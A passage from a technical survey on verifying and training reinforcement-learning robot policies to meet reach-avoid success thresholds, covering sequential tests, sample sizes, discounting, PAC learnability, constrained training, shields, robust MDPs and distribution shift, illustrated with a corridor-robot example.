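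Robotics researchers now use such methods to compare policies. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding trials to an inconclusive comparison invalidates an ordinary test. Their sequential test, STEP, needs up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) present N-SCORE, which uses a stake like the one above. The stake grows when the new policy outperforms the old one and shrinks when it does worse. The method adjusts the size of the bets based on the results so far.

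### Testing many policies and keeping the one that passes

Training usually produces a series of checkpoints, which are versions of the policy saved at different moments. Suppose there are 20, each with a reach probability of 0.93, and we give each its own 59-run test. A single checkpoint passes with probability 0.93⁵⁹ = 0.014, but the chance that at least one passes is about 24 percent, from 1 − (1 − 0.014)²⁰. If all 20 had reach probabilities just below 0.95, that chance would be about 63 percent. A report that mentions only the checkpoint that passed would look the same as a report on a policy tested only once.

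D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) face this problem on a large scale in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, because their method tests many randomly chosen policies. They divide the permitted error among the tests. With 20 checkpoints, each test may then be wrong only 0.25 percent of the time, which requires 117 runs without a failure per checkpoint. It often takes fewer runs to choose the most promising checkpoint from preliminary runs and then test only that one with 59 new runs, leaving the preliminary runs out of the test.

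Retraining after a failed test raises the same problem. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a policy, test it on random scenarios, add any failures to the training set and train again. Each new version has to pass a complete new test, and the guarantee covers only the final version: with 99 percent confidence, that version breaks a safety limit or misses its performance target in at most 1 percent of scenarios. The zero-failure rule requires 459 clean runs for this. Restarting the test prevents old results from counting towards a new policy, but each version still gets another chance to pass by luck. If 20 versions in a row all just missed the requirement, the chance that one of them would pass is up to 18 percent.

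When the number of tests isn't known in advance, D'Argenio and colleagues allocate a fixed fraction of the remaining error budget to each batch of tests, so the total never exceeds the original budget. With a budget of 5 percent and a fraction of one half, the first version of a policy would need 72 clean runs, the second 86 and the third 99.

The experiments by Curcio and colleagues also show why such tests are useful. They compared their policies with four trained by standard deep reinforcement learning methods, on balancing a pole and flying a quadrotor. The standard policies had all converged to similar rewards, yet they all failed the test. On the pole, the two best broke a safety limit in about 2.6 percent of scenarios, which is too often for a 99 percent threshold but not for a 95 percent one. On the quadrotor, failure rates ranged from 5 to 48 percent.

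### Runs that hit the time limit

Each test run has to end at some point, and the robot may still be in the corridor when it does. If we count such runs as failures, we are testing the requirement with a deadline. A policy that passes also meets the requirement without a deadline, since extra time can't lower the probability of reaching a good state. But a policy that meets the requirement without a deadline may fail the test for lack of time, as "slow" would with a limit of ten steps.

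Leaving out the unfinished runs is riskier. If broken robots look the same as waiting ones, we can classify only the runs that reach the goal, and the success rate among those is 100 percent under any policy. GS and colleagues count every run that does not reach its goal as a failure, because a policy could otherwise avoid all safety violations by ending its runs early. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats unfinished runs as failures. It allows up to 600 steps per run and usually uses more than two thousand runs per policy. The simulated values of the simpler controllers that it extracts from the neural policies were close to the values computed by model checking.

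To reject a policy when the requirement has no deadline, we must know that the unfinished runs will never succeed. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) explain in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* that sampling alone cannot establish this. A robot that has stood still for a thousand steps may be stuck for good, or it may leave on the next one. We also need some knowledge of the system, such as a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. If every possible move has a probability of at least 0.01, a robot that can leave has less than a 5 percent chance of standing still for 299 steps. If it stands still that long, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it is stuck.

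According to Ashok and colleagues, the first published method for requirements without a deadline was incorrect. Several later methods needed information about the system that is as hard to obtain as the answer. Another was correct but could need simulations longer than the age of the universe for a chain of 12 states. Their own algorithm needs only the lower bound on transition probabilities and often gives reasonably precise results within minutes, though it must store what it learns about each state.

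Wang and colleagues instead choose the time limit during the test by checking the requirement and its opposite together. In the corridor, they would extend the limit until the results show that either more than 95 percent of robots have crossed or more than 5 percent have broken.

### Very rare failures

A failure that occurs in one run out of a thousand has a 94 percent chance of not appearing in 59 test runs. For a threshold of 0.999999, even the zero-failure rule requires 3 million runs. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million to within 10 percent of its value requires about 384 million runs.

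Rare-event simulation can reduce these numbers if we control the simulator. Importance sampling makes failures more common and corrects for this afterwards. Say a robot breaks with probability 0.000001 on its only attempt. We could simulate it with a breaking probability of 0.5 and count each broken robot as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002 of a failure. The average is still one in a million, but 384 runs now give the precision that took 384 million before. If a run has many steps, we multiply together the ratios for all the steps. The hard part is knowing which events to make more common. If the altered simulation makes one route to failure even rarer, we will probably miss it.

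Importance splitting leaves the probabilities as they are and copies the runs that come close to failure. Suppose a drone has to drift one metre off course, and then two, before it can hit a wall. One run in a hundred drifts one metre, one in a hundred of those drifts two, and one in a hundred of those hits the wall. The simulator saves the states of the drones that drift one metre, starts many new runs from them, and does the same at two metres. A few thousand runs are enough to estimate the probability of each stage, and multiplying the three estimates gives a collision probability of about one in a million.

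Neither method produces a simple count of independent successes, so the Clopper-Pearson interval no longer applies. The normal interval can be badly wrong for weighted averages in which a rare outcome has a large weight. Budde and colleagues tested this interval on a model where a rare but very high reward determines the average. With 500 runs, the 95 percent interval contained the true value only about 39 percent of the time.

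Another approach is to search for failures directly. This is a good way to find faults, but we can't infer how often the policy fails in ordinary runs from its failure rate on deliberately difficult cases. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) add in *Test Where Decisions Matter* that a search that finds no failures gives no assurance either, unless its coverage is measured.

With a complete MDP, it is possible to prove whether a policy meets the threshold instead of estimating it statistically. The method checks the policy's action only in the states where the choice matters most, then computes the best and worst results that any policy with those actions could have. In the corridor, even the worst possible policy reaches the goal with probability 0.957, so a threshold of 0.95 needs no test. For a threshold of 0.96, checking the policy's action in *start* is enough.

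### How many runs robot policies get in practice

Tests on real robots are usually much smaller than any of this. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on learned policies for robot hands. Of the 89 that include experiments on a real robot, 19 never give the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the median is 15 and the most common number is 10. We can calculate what such tests could show at best, if every run succeeded:

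| Successful runs, no failures | Highest threshold supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.94 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

A typical test of this kind could not show a success rate of 95 percent even if every run succeeded. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports the interval for every possible outcome of its ten trials, each of which generates and trains a new policy. Even for ten successes, the interval runs from 0.72 to 1.00. The largest standard protocol that Abuelsamen discusses, from the Toyota Research Institute, uses 50 runs per task on hardware and 200 in simulation. The hardware runs would fall just short of showing a 95 percent success rate even without a failure, while the simulated runs could show it with up to four failures.

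Abuelsamen proposes about 100 real runs per task, which is enough to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points. That is a sensible target for research papers, but too coarse to distinguish a policy at 0.96 from one at 0.93. Automation can make larger tests feasible. One system in the review completed about 850 runs of a robot arm in 24 hours. At that rate, the 5,000 runs for "fast" would take six days, and the 3 million runs for a threshold of 0.999999 would take almost ten years.

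Grading partial progress, instead of recording only success or failure, is one of two main ways to get more information from each real run. Snyder and colleagues found that N-SCORE with such grades needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than fixed-length tests to distinguish two policies. This helps with comparing policies but not directly with showing that one meets a threshold on success, because a policy that always completes nine tenths of the task would get a high grade and still never reach a good state.

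The other is to supplement real runs with simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) does this to get a confidence interval for real performance. Abuelsamen reports that pairing real and simulated runs can reduce the number of hardware trials by up to a quarter if their results are closely correlated, but does not reduce it if they are unrelated.

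## Can a policy be trained to meet the threshold?

The simplest way to train a policy to meet the threshold is to use the undiscounted reward introduced earlier, 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, because its expected total is the probability of reaching the goal. If the learner finds the policy that maximizes this probability and that policy misses the threshold, no policy can meet it.

### Discounting can reverse the ranking

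Most training methods discount later rewards, though, which can rank "fast" above "slow". With a discount factor γ, arriving at step T earns γᵀ instead of 1, so the expected return is 0.90γ/(1 − 0.06γ) for "fast" and 0.30γ/(1 − 0.69γ) for "slow".

| Discount factor | fast | slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.947 | 0.937 |
| 0.999 | 0.956 | 0.965 |
| 1 (none) | 0.957 | 0.968 |

(The values given earlier for 0.99 were one percent higher because we didn't discount the first attempt.) The order of "slow" and "fast" changes at a discount factor of about 0.995, but calculating that factor requires the probabilities, which a learner doesn't know. Suppose each slow attempt were a tenth as likely to reach the goal or break, with probabilities 0.03 and 0.001, and otherwise stayed put. The reach probability would still be 0.968, but with a factor of 0.999 "slow" would be worth only 0.937, and "fast" would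 again be worth more.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that if the designer has to fix the reward and the discount factor before knowing the transition probabilities, some probabilities will make the highest-reward policy differ from the one most likely to reach the goal. This is true even if the reward depends on the whole history. In the paper's example, one action leads straight to the goal and the other to a waiting state that the agent never leaves, so any sensible reward must favour the first. The probabilities then change slightly, so that the first action occasionally fails and the waiting state leads to the goal with a tiny probability at each step. The second action now reaches the goal with probability 1, but the discounted rewards hardly change and still favour the first.

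They also show that an average reward avoids the problem. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every step after it first reaches a good state, and its score is the limit of the average reward per step as the run grows longer. A run that reaches a good state scores 1, however late it arrives, and any other run scores 0, so the expected score is again the probability of reaching a good state.

Since γᵀ is never more than 1, the discounted value cannot exceed the reach probability. A discounted value of 0.95 or more therefore proves that the policy meets a threshold of 0.95, but a lower value does not prove that it fails. Both corridor policies meet this threshold, and they pass the check with a discount factor of 0.999 but not with 0.99.

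### Why no fixed amount of experience is enough

Maximizing the undiscounted reward maximizes the probability of reaching the goal, but a learner still has to find a policy that does this. The usual standard for learning algorithms is a PAC guarantee. We choose an error, say 0.1, and a confidence level, say 95 percent. These and the numbers of states and actions determine how many steps of experience the algorithm needs before it returns a policy. With the chosen confidence, that policy's success probability is within 0.1 of the best possible. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that no algorithm can give this guarantee for "eventually reach the goal".

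The argument compares two environments. In both, the agent has two actions, A and B, and nearly always stays where it is. In the first environment, A leads to the goal with a tiny probability p, and B leads to a dead end with the same probability. In the second, their effects are swapped. Repeating the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, and repeating the wrong one never does.

Until the agent moves for the first time, its experience is the same in both environments, and the learner can only guess which action is right. In at least one of the two it will guess wrong at least half the time. The chance of not having moved after N steps is at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so to keep the probability of a wrong answer below δ, the learner needs

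N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For a confidence level of 95 percent, δ is 0.05.

| p | Least number of steps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | 2.3 million |

For any number of samples the algorithm fixes in advance, it will fail if p is small enough, and p cannot be inferred from the numbers of states and actions. Requiring only a success probability of 0.95, rather than a nearly optimal policy, does not help. Any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy reaches 0.95 in both.

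The full theorem covers every formula of linear temporal logic, a language that expresses conditions on runs using operators such as F, G and U. A formula is learnable in this sense only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a run satisfies it. "Never enter a bad state" is therefore not learnable either. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on the two environments, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples the algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

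The theorem implies that a developer cannot know before training whether a given training budget will produce a policy that meets the threshold. The trained policy may still meet it, and passing 59 fresh test runs is as much evidence for that policy as for one from any other source.

The theorem does not apply to discounted rewards. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), by the same three researchers, shows that an objective is learnable if, for any chosen margin of error, some finite number of initial steps determines a run's score to within that margin. With a discount factor of 0.99, nothing that happens after step 459 can change the score for a first arrival by more than 0.01. Without a discount, two runs can be identical for a million steps and still score 1 and 0, because one arrives on the next step and the other never does. The discount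 makes the objective learnable because it gives little weight to late arrivals, which is also why it can rank policies wrongly.

### What a learner could know beforehand

Setting a deadline is the most direct way to get around the theorem. "Reach the goal within k steps" is learnable because the first k steps always show whether it was met. But k is hard to choose without knowing the environment, because a deadline that is too short favours "fast" over "slow".

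Another option is to know a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. Such a bound excludes environments with a very small p. The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues, described above for testing, also learns policies under this assumption. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* replaces the known bound with a series of guesses. In stage k, the algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. It runs simulations, builds a partial model from them, and computes the best policy in that model, aiming for an error of at most 1/2ᵏ with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ.

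For the corridor, the guess becomes correct in stage 7, since 1/128 is less than 0.01, the probability of the rarest transition. By coincidence, 1/128 is also less than 0.0103, the gap between the reach probabilities of "fast" and "slow". From then on, any policy within the permitted error must be "slow". The stages' failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage the algorithm returns only optimal policies.

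The learner cannot detect when it has reached that stage, because it is not given the probability of the rarest transition or the size of the gap. A general formula gives the smallest possible gap, but it is so cautious that using it for the corridor would move the decisive stage from 7 to 98. The proof also requires far more simulations than anyone would run, so the implementation includes practical adjustments.

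On nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the policies stopped improving at stage 2 in the median case. The computed bounds on the success probability took much longer to converge. On one benchmark, based on the dining philosophers problem, the gap between them only began to narrow around stage 16. The algorithm can therefore find an optimal policy long before it can show how good that policy is. Someone who needs evidence that the policy meets a threshold has to wait for the bounds to tighten or test the policy separately.

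A bound on the time to the goal also restores the guarantee. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) uses the expected conditional distance, which earlier research introduced for MDPs. In an MDP, this distance is based on the policy that arrives soonest among those with the highest reach probability, and it equals that policy's average number of steps over successful runs. For the corridor, that policy is "slow" and the distance is 3.2. Failed runs are excluded because a run that never arrives would make the average infinite.

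Suppose we know that the distance is at most L. By Markov's inequality, at most a share ε of the successful runs can take more than L/ε steps, since otherwise the average would exceed L. "Eventually" can therefore be replaced by a deadline at little cost. To get within ε of the best reach probability, it is enough to learn a policy for a deadline of

2(L + 1)/ε

steps, with half of the error going to the deadline and half to the learning. With L = 4 and ε = 0.01, the deadline is 1,000 steps. This is generous, as 15 steps would do for "slow". In the two environments of the impossibility proof, the distance is 1/p, so a known L rules out every p below 1/L.

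Asadi and colleagues extend the idea to games in which one player tries to reach the goal, an opponent tries to prevent it, and neither sees the other's states. The number of samples in their guarantee grows with the seventh power of L and the tenth power of 1/ε. Halving the error therefore takes about a thousand times as many samples, so the result mainly shows that learning is possible in principle, rather than giving a practical sample size. They leave open how to estimate L for a given system. Knowing the smallest transition probability gives a bound on L, but a loose one. For the corridor, it is 100³, or a million steps, instead of 3.2.

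### Constraints on cost and constraints on probability

Often the developer wants a policy that meets the threshold and is also fast or uses few resources. Constrained training treats these as separate goals. In a constrained MDP, every step has a cost as well as a reward, and the learner maximises expected reward while keeping the expected total cost below a limit.

A limit on expected cost is a limit on the probability of failure only if a failed run costs exactly 1 and a successful run costs 0. Other ways of charging for failure can change the meaning of the limit a great deal:

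| How failure is charged | Share of failed runs that a limit of 0.05 allows |
|---|---|
| 1 per failed run | 5% |
| 1 per step in a bad state, with 10 such steps per failed run | 0.5% |
| 0.1 per failed run, because the damage is minor | 50% |
| 1 per failed run, discounted by 0.99 per step, with failure at step 100 | 13.7% |

The discounted version is easy to overlook because many algorithms discount both costs and rewards. For a requirement to reach a goal, the designer also has to add a deadline, because a run that never reaches the goal has no particular moment at which to assign a cost for the failure.

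Counting every violation does have an advantage for learning, because it distinguishes a policy that is nearly safe from one that is not safe at all. Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use the count as a training signal but state the constraint differently: the probability that a run has a cost of zero must be at least the threshold. Their learner maximises

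λ × reward − (1 − λ) × cost,

and it adjusts λ during training. When the evidence suggests that the policy meets the threshold, reward gets more weight, and otherwise cost does.

The program counts runs with and without violations. It initially assumes that every success probability is equally likely, then uses the counts to compute the probability that the true value is above the threshold. The user sets the required confidence separately from the threshold. For a threshold of 0.95 and a confidence of 95 percent, 58 consecutive runs without a violation are enough, one fewer than in the ordinary test. In the final check, the program also evaluates the result after every run, so a policy just below the threshold passes slightly more often than the standards of the previous section allow.

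The method looks for policies that always take the same action in the same state. In the corridor, with a threshold of 0.96, this rules out the coin-tossing policy and leaves only "slow", which needs twice as many attempts. The weighting also doesn't ensure safety during training.

### Minimum cost with a reach-avoid threshold

Pan and colleagues train policies for the objective described earlier, meeting a reach-avoid threshold at the lowest cost. They start from the discounted value at the beginning of this section, which is a guaranteed lower bound on the reach-avoid probability. The bound becomes very low over long runs. For example, a policy that always succeeds but needs 300 steps has a discounted value of only 0.05 with a discount factor of 0.99.

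Dividing the discounted value by a compensation factor, the average of γᵀ over successful runs, corrects for this. For "fast" with γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.989, and 0.947/0.989 recovers the true 0.957. In practice, a network estimates the factor from successful runs. If that estimate is too low, the resulting probability is too high, so the corrected value is no longer a guaranteed bound.

A reward that arrives only at the goal also gives the learner little feedback. The method therefore uses a second equation, in which each state's value lies between −1 at the goal and 1 in unsafe states, though the paper allows any scale. Elsewhere, a state's value is the discounted average of its successors' values, capped by a function the designer chooses, such as one that grows with distance from the goal. This gives useful feedback even in states from which the policy has never succeeded. With the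 sign reversed, the value is again a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of success, but a more conservative one, because each unsafe run now cancels a successful one. For "fast", the bound can be at most 0.957 − 0.043 = 0.915, even without discounting, so it cannot prove that the policy meets a threshold of 0.95, even though the policy does.

In each round of training, the algorithm mainly reduces cost in states where the corrected estimate is at least p, and raises the probability of success in the other states. If reducing cost would lower the probability of success in the first group, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each update.

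The experiments used simulated robots and vehicles, some with random disturbances of 10 percent added to their actions. All policies were trained with p = 0.5, and these were the shares of runs that reached the goal:

| Task | With the basic discounted equation | With the second equation |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (noisy) | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Hopper (noisy) | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| PointGoal | 0.45 | 0.78 |
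| FixedWing | 0.47 | 0.88 |

On the noisy tasks, the method had lower costs and higher success rates than every alternative it was compared with, including several kinds of constrained training. Every policy trained with the second equation far exceeded the 0.5 threshold it was trained to meet, but none reached 0.95.

Raising p did not raise the success rate to match. On the Hopper task, p = 0 produced a robot that barely moved and so had a low cost. Any value from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while values from 0.8 upwards made the cost much higher for little gain. In these experiments, p acted more like a weight on success than a threshold. The convergence proof is consistent with this, since it shows that training converges to a local optimum of the corrected objective but not that the resulting policy meets p.

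### Shields that block risky actions

Constrained training usually allows violations while the policy is learning. A shield is a separate component that removes dangerous actions before the policy can choose them, both during training and afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) computes the risks of critical decisions by model checking and lets the learner optimise its reward among the remaining actions. In Pac-Man and a service-robot task, learning with the shield took orders of magnitude fewer episodes.

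The simplest rule for a shield is a limit on the risk of each step, but small risks add up. If every step is safe with probability 0.999, then 100 steps are all safe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905, and 1,000 steps with probability 0.368. For 100 steps to all be safe with probability 0.95, each step must be safe with probability of about 0.9995. When the number of steps is unknown, no positive limit per step is strict enough. The robot that hardly moves has a risk of only 0.00005 at each step, but it breaks in 5 percent of runs.

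*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) gives the shield a risk budget for the whole run instead. It notes that the earlier probabilistic shields had no formal guarantee and could exceed the intended risk. The state includes the current budget, which is the probability of failure still permitted from that point on. With each action, the learner also chooses a budget for every possible next state. The average of these new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, must not exceed the current one, and each must be at least the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from that state. The program computes these lowest probabilities beforehand by interval iteration.

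In the corridor, for example, a threshold of 0.96 leaves a budget of 0.04 for breaking. The lowest possible probability of breaking from *start* is 0.032, achieved by always going slow. The shield blocks a fast first attempt because it would use the whole 0.04, and the runs that remain in *start* would add at least 0.06 × 0.032, bringing the total to 0.042. A slow first attempt uses 0.01 and leaves 0.03 for the 69 percent of runs still in *start*, or 0.043 for each of them. The robot can then go fast from the second attempt on. If it does, it breaks with probability 0.039 and needs 1.7 attempts on average. A shield that limited the risk of each step to 2 percent would allow only slow attempts.

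Every policy trained inside such a shield provably stays within the budget, including during training. The shield also allows random mixtures of actions, and as the computed failure probabilities approach the exact ones, the best shielded policy becomes as good as the best policy that respects the limit. In experiments on small grid worlds, a data buffer and a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, the shielded learner kept to its limits, which ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent. Two standard methods of constrained training also learned to respect the limits, but neither earned a good reward on every task. Learning was somewhat slower with the shield, especially where the safe route was hard to find.

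The guarantee depends on knowing the part of the environment that determines safety. In Pac-Man, this meant the ghost's movements but not the coins' positions. The guarantee also covers only the "avoid" half of a reach-avoid requirement, since a robot that stood still forever would stay within its budget without ever reaching the goal.

According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), a shield that rejects unsafe actions, even one with perfect safety information, may keep the learner from finding the best policy. The paper instead proposes a differentiable shield, so that training can account for the shield's influence on the policy.

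*ProSh* (2025) does not need a known model. It still uses a risk budget, but it learns an estimate of the lowest achievable risk from experience. Its guarantee is only as good as this estimate, which is likely to be poor early in training. The theory so far focuses on deterministic environments, so it does not yet cover the corridor robot.

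## Does the guarantee survive when the real environment differs from the model?

Model checkers, certificates and shields rely on the transition probabilities they are given, and test runs only measure how a policy performs in the environment where it was tested. If the real environment differs slightly from the modeled or tested one, the guarantee may no longer hold. Suppose the slow robot breaks with probability 0.02 per attempt instead of 0.01, and stays in *start* with probability 0.68 instead of 0.69. Its reach probability falls from 0.968 to 0.30/0.32 = 0.9375, below the threshold of 0.95.

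The drop is three times the error because a slow robot makes about three attempts, each carrying the extra risk, while "fast" usually needs only one. If the probability of breaking under "fast" also rises by 0.01, to 0.05, its reach probability is 0.90/0.95 = 0.947. That also misses the threshold, but "fast" is now the better policy.

This mistake is easy to make when estimating the probabilities from data. If one of 100 slow attempts breaks the robot, the natural estimate is 0.01. But if the true probability were 0.02, there would still be a 40 percent chance of seeing one breakage or none. Marzari and colleagues list the problem as an open challenge, since most verification methods assume that the environment's behaviour is known or accurately approximated.

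### Ranges instead of exact probabilities

A robust MDP gives a set of possible values for the transition probabilities, and the policy has to meet the threshold for the worst of them. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe this as a game in which the agent picks an action and an imaginary opponent called nature then picks the probabilities from the permitted set. The interval MDPs that Bacci and Parker used for regions of states are a simple case, with a separate range for each transition. Value iteration still works if each round uses the worst permitted values. If "slow" breaks with a probability between 0.01 and 0.02, nature always chooses 0.02, and the guaranteed reach probability is 0.9375.

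This caution can change which policy looks best. Suppose we know more precisely that the probability of "fast" breaking the robot is between 0.040 and 0.045. Its worst case is then 0.90/0.945 = 0.952, so "fast" meets the threshold of 0.95 and "slow" does not. A cautious designer would choose "fast", even though it breaks more robots than "slow" if the original table is correct.

Giving each probability its own range can also combine conditions that never occur together. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) gives the example of a drone that the wind may push into an obstacle on the left or on the right, but probably not both. Suppose a robot must pass a shelf on its left and then one on its right, and in still air it hits each with probability 0.02. A draught to the left raises the first probability to 0.04 and lowers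 the second to 0, and a draught to the right does the opposite. Under any steady draught up to that strength, the robot passes both shelves with probability at least 0.96. But a model with a range of 0 to 0.04 for each shelf allows the worst value at both, so it guarantees only 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.922.

The lower figure would be right if the draught could turn while the robot was between the shelves. Suilen and colleagues distinguish such models, where the probabilities may change at each step, from models where they stay fixed. They also distinguish sets of possible probabilities by whether the probabilities in one state limit those in another. Independence between states and actions is called rectangularity. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that dropping this assumption makes the values less conservative but harder to compute.

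### Sampling whole environments

We can keep related probabilities together by sampling whole environments. For a drone, one environment might be a day's weather, which affects every part of the flight. This leads to a claim with several layers:

with confidence at least 1 − δ, at least a share 1 − ε of environments have a reach probability of at least p under this policy.

Here p applies to the runs within one environment, ε is the share of environments that may fall below p, and δ is the chance that the sampled environments were misleading.

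Suppose a policy reaches a good state with probability at least 0.95 in 95 percent of environments, and we know nothing about the others. The guaranteed success rate over all environments is then 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Raising both numbers to about 0.975 would guarantee 0.95 overall, but the policy might still always fail in a few environments.

The scenario approach is a standard way to establish such claims. In its simplest form, we fix the policy, sample N new environments, compute the reach probability in each, and use the lowest value as p. The claim can be wrong only if all N samples missed the worst fraction ε of environments, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. The 59-run test uses the same arithmetic, with runs instead of environments. At 99 percent confidence, 300 environments give an ε of about 0.015. We rely on samples because, as *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain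 MDPs* (2019) notes, computing the exact share of environments that meet a specification is undecidable in general, even if we know how the conditions are distributed.

The guarantee also depends on whether one policy has to work in every environment. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (2021) applied the scenario approach to a drone model with 900 random parameters. But Schnitzer, Abate and Parker point out in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) that this guarantees only that a good enough policy exists for a new environment. The drone might need a different policy every day, and would have to know that day's conditions to choose it.

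Schnitzer and colleagues certify a single policy without knowing the transition probabilities in any environment or how the environments are distributed. For most tasks they sampled 600 environments, using 300 to train the policy and the other 300 to check it. They recorded up to a million runs in each environment. For each environment used for checking, they turned the counts from its runs into an interval MDP that contains the true environment with probability at least 0.9999. The policy's worst-case reach probability in this interval MDP is a lower bound on its reach probability in the true environment.

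These lower bounds may be wrong. The chance that all 300 are right is only guaranteed to be at least 0.9999³⁰⁰ = 0.970, which is less than the 99 percent confidence they wanted for the whole claim. Their proof therefore allows for a few wrong bounds, which raises ε from 0.015 to 0.027.

| Task | Lowest true success probability in the sampled environments | Certified p | Guaranteed limit on the share of worse environments | Share found in 1,000 new environments |
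|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone among obstacles | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Aircraft avoiding a collision | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |

The certified values are close to the true ones, so little was lost by estimating each environment from runs. But the certified values are all far below 0.95. For the drone, the guaranteed success rate over all environments is 0.973 × 0.710 = 0.69. The real rate is probably higher, since 0.710 is for the worst sampled environment. Ignoring the five worst gives a higher p, but raises the limit on the share of environments that do worse than p to 5.2 percent.

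All of this took place in simulation. Schnitzer and colleagues compare sampling an environment to taking the drone outside on a new day, so sampling 300 real environments would take 300 days of testing, with many flights each day.

Choosing between policies at random can help when the robot may face several environments. Suppose the policy "fast" succeeds with probability 0.98 on dry floors and 0.92 on wet ones, "slow" succeeds with probability 0.92 on dry floors and 0.98 on wet ones, and the robot cannot tell which floor it is on. Either policy alone has a worst case of 0.92. A robot that picks one by tossing a coin before the first attempt, then keeps to it, succeeds with probability 0.95 on both floors. Rickard and colleagues include such mixed policies in their search for this reason, although they found that the search took a great deal of computation. They also warn that a policy with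 unlimited memory may fit the sampled environments too closely and do worse in new ones.

### Models learned from data

Sometimes the only information available is recorded data from a single system, without trustworthy ranges or a supply of environments. *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2024) uses such data to train a network that predicts the next state. The network's weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values, so its predictions can express uncertainty about the environment as well as noise. The method then works backwards from the goal over a grid of states to compute a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal in time without entering an unsafe state.

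The experiments used a puck that has to move around obstacles, in three layouts. With policies from ordinary reinforcement learning, about 80 percent of simulated runs succeeded, but the lower bound on the probability of success averaged only about 0.2 over the state space. With policies optimised for the bound, at least 94 percent of runs succeeded and the average bound was between 0.60 and 0.79. Each certification covered 50 steps and took about six hours on 90 processor cores.

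The bound is valid only for the learned model, and it depends on how that model was trained. In one layout, Wicker and colleagues trained the network with two standard methods and certified the policies learned with each. The average bound was 0.40 with one method and 0.21 with the other. They attribute the higher bound to that method's known tendency to underestimate uncertainty. A higher bound can therefore result from an overconfident model rather than a safer policy.

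The calculation also draws new weights at every step, as if the environment kept changing. In the corridor, this could hide a serious risk. Suppose the data leave two equally likely possibilities for "slow", that the robot breaks with probability 0 or with probability 0.02 at each attempt. If the model draws again at each attempt, the robot breaks with probability 0.01 on average and its reach probability is 0.968, which meets the requirement. But in a real corridor the break probability is fixed. If it is 0, "slow" always succeeds, and if it is 0.02, "slow" succeeds with probability 0.9375 and fails the requirement.

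### Changes outside the ranges and samples

The scenario approach assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the sampled ones. If that distribution changes, which is called distribution shift, the guarantee can fail even if every individual environment is familiar. Suppose 5 percent of the sampled days were stormy, and the policy has a reach probability of 0.95 on all other days but no guarantee on stormy days. The guaranteed success rate is then 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. If 30 percent of days are stormy in winter, it drops to 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665.

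Ranges do not help with events that the model leaves out. Schnitzer and colleagues assume for most of their work that all environments have the same possible transitions and differ only in the probabilities. If someone starts leaving carts in the corridor, and a slow robot gets permanently stuck behind one with probability 0.01 per attempt, its reach probability is again 0.30/0.32 = 0.9375, even if the range for breaking was correct.

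An adversary can make a rare failure common. A robot that misreads one particular sticker as open floor could pass any test in corridors without the sticker, then fail every time once somebody puts it up. Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, compute how much damage such manipulation can do. In each state, they collect every action the policy would take if an attacker changed its observation by up to a set amount. They then use a model checker to find the worst result the attacker could cause by choosing among these actions. The policy counts as robust if the attack cannot shift the probability by more than a chosen limit.

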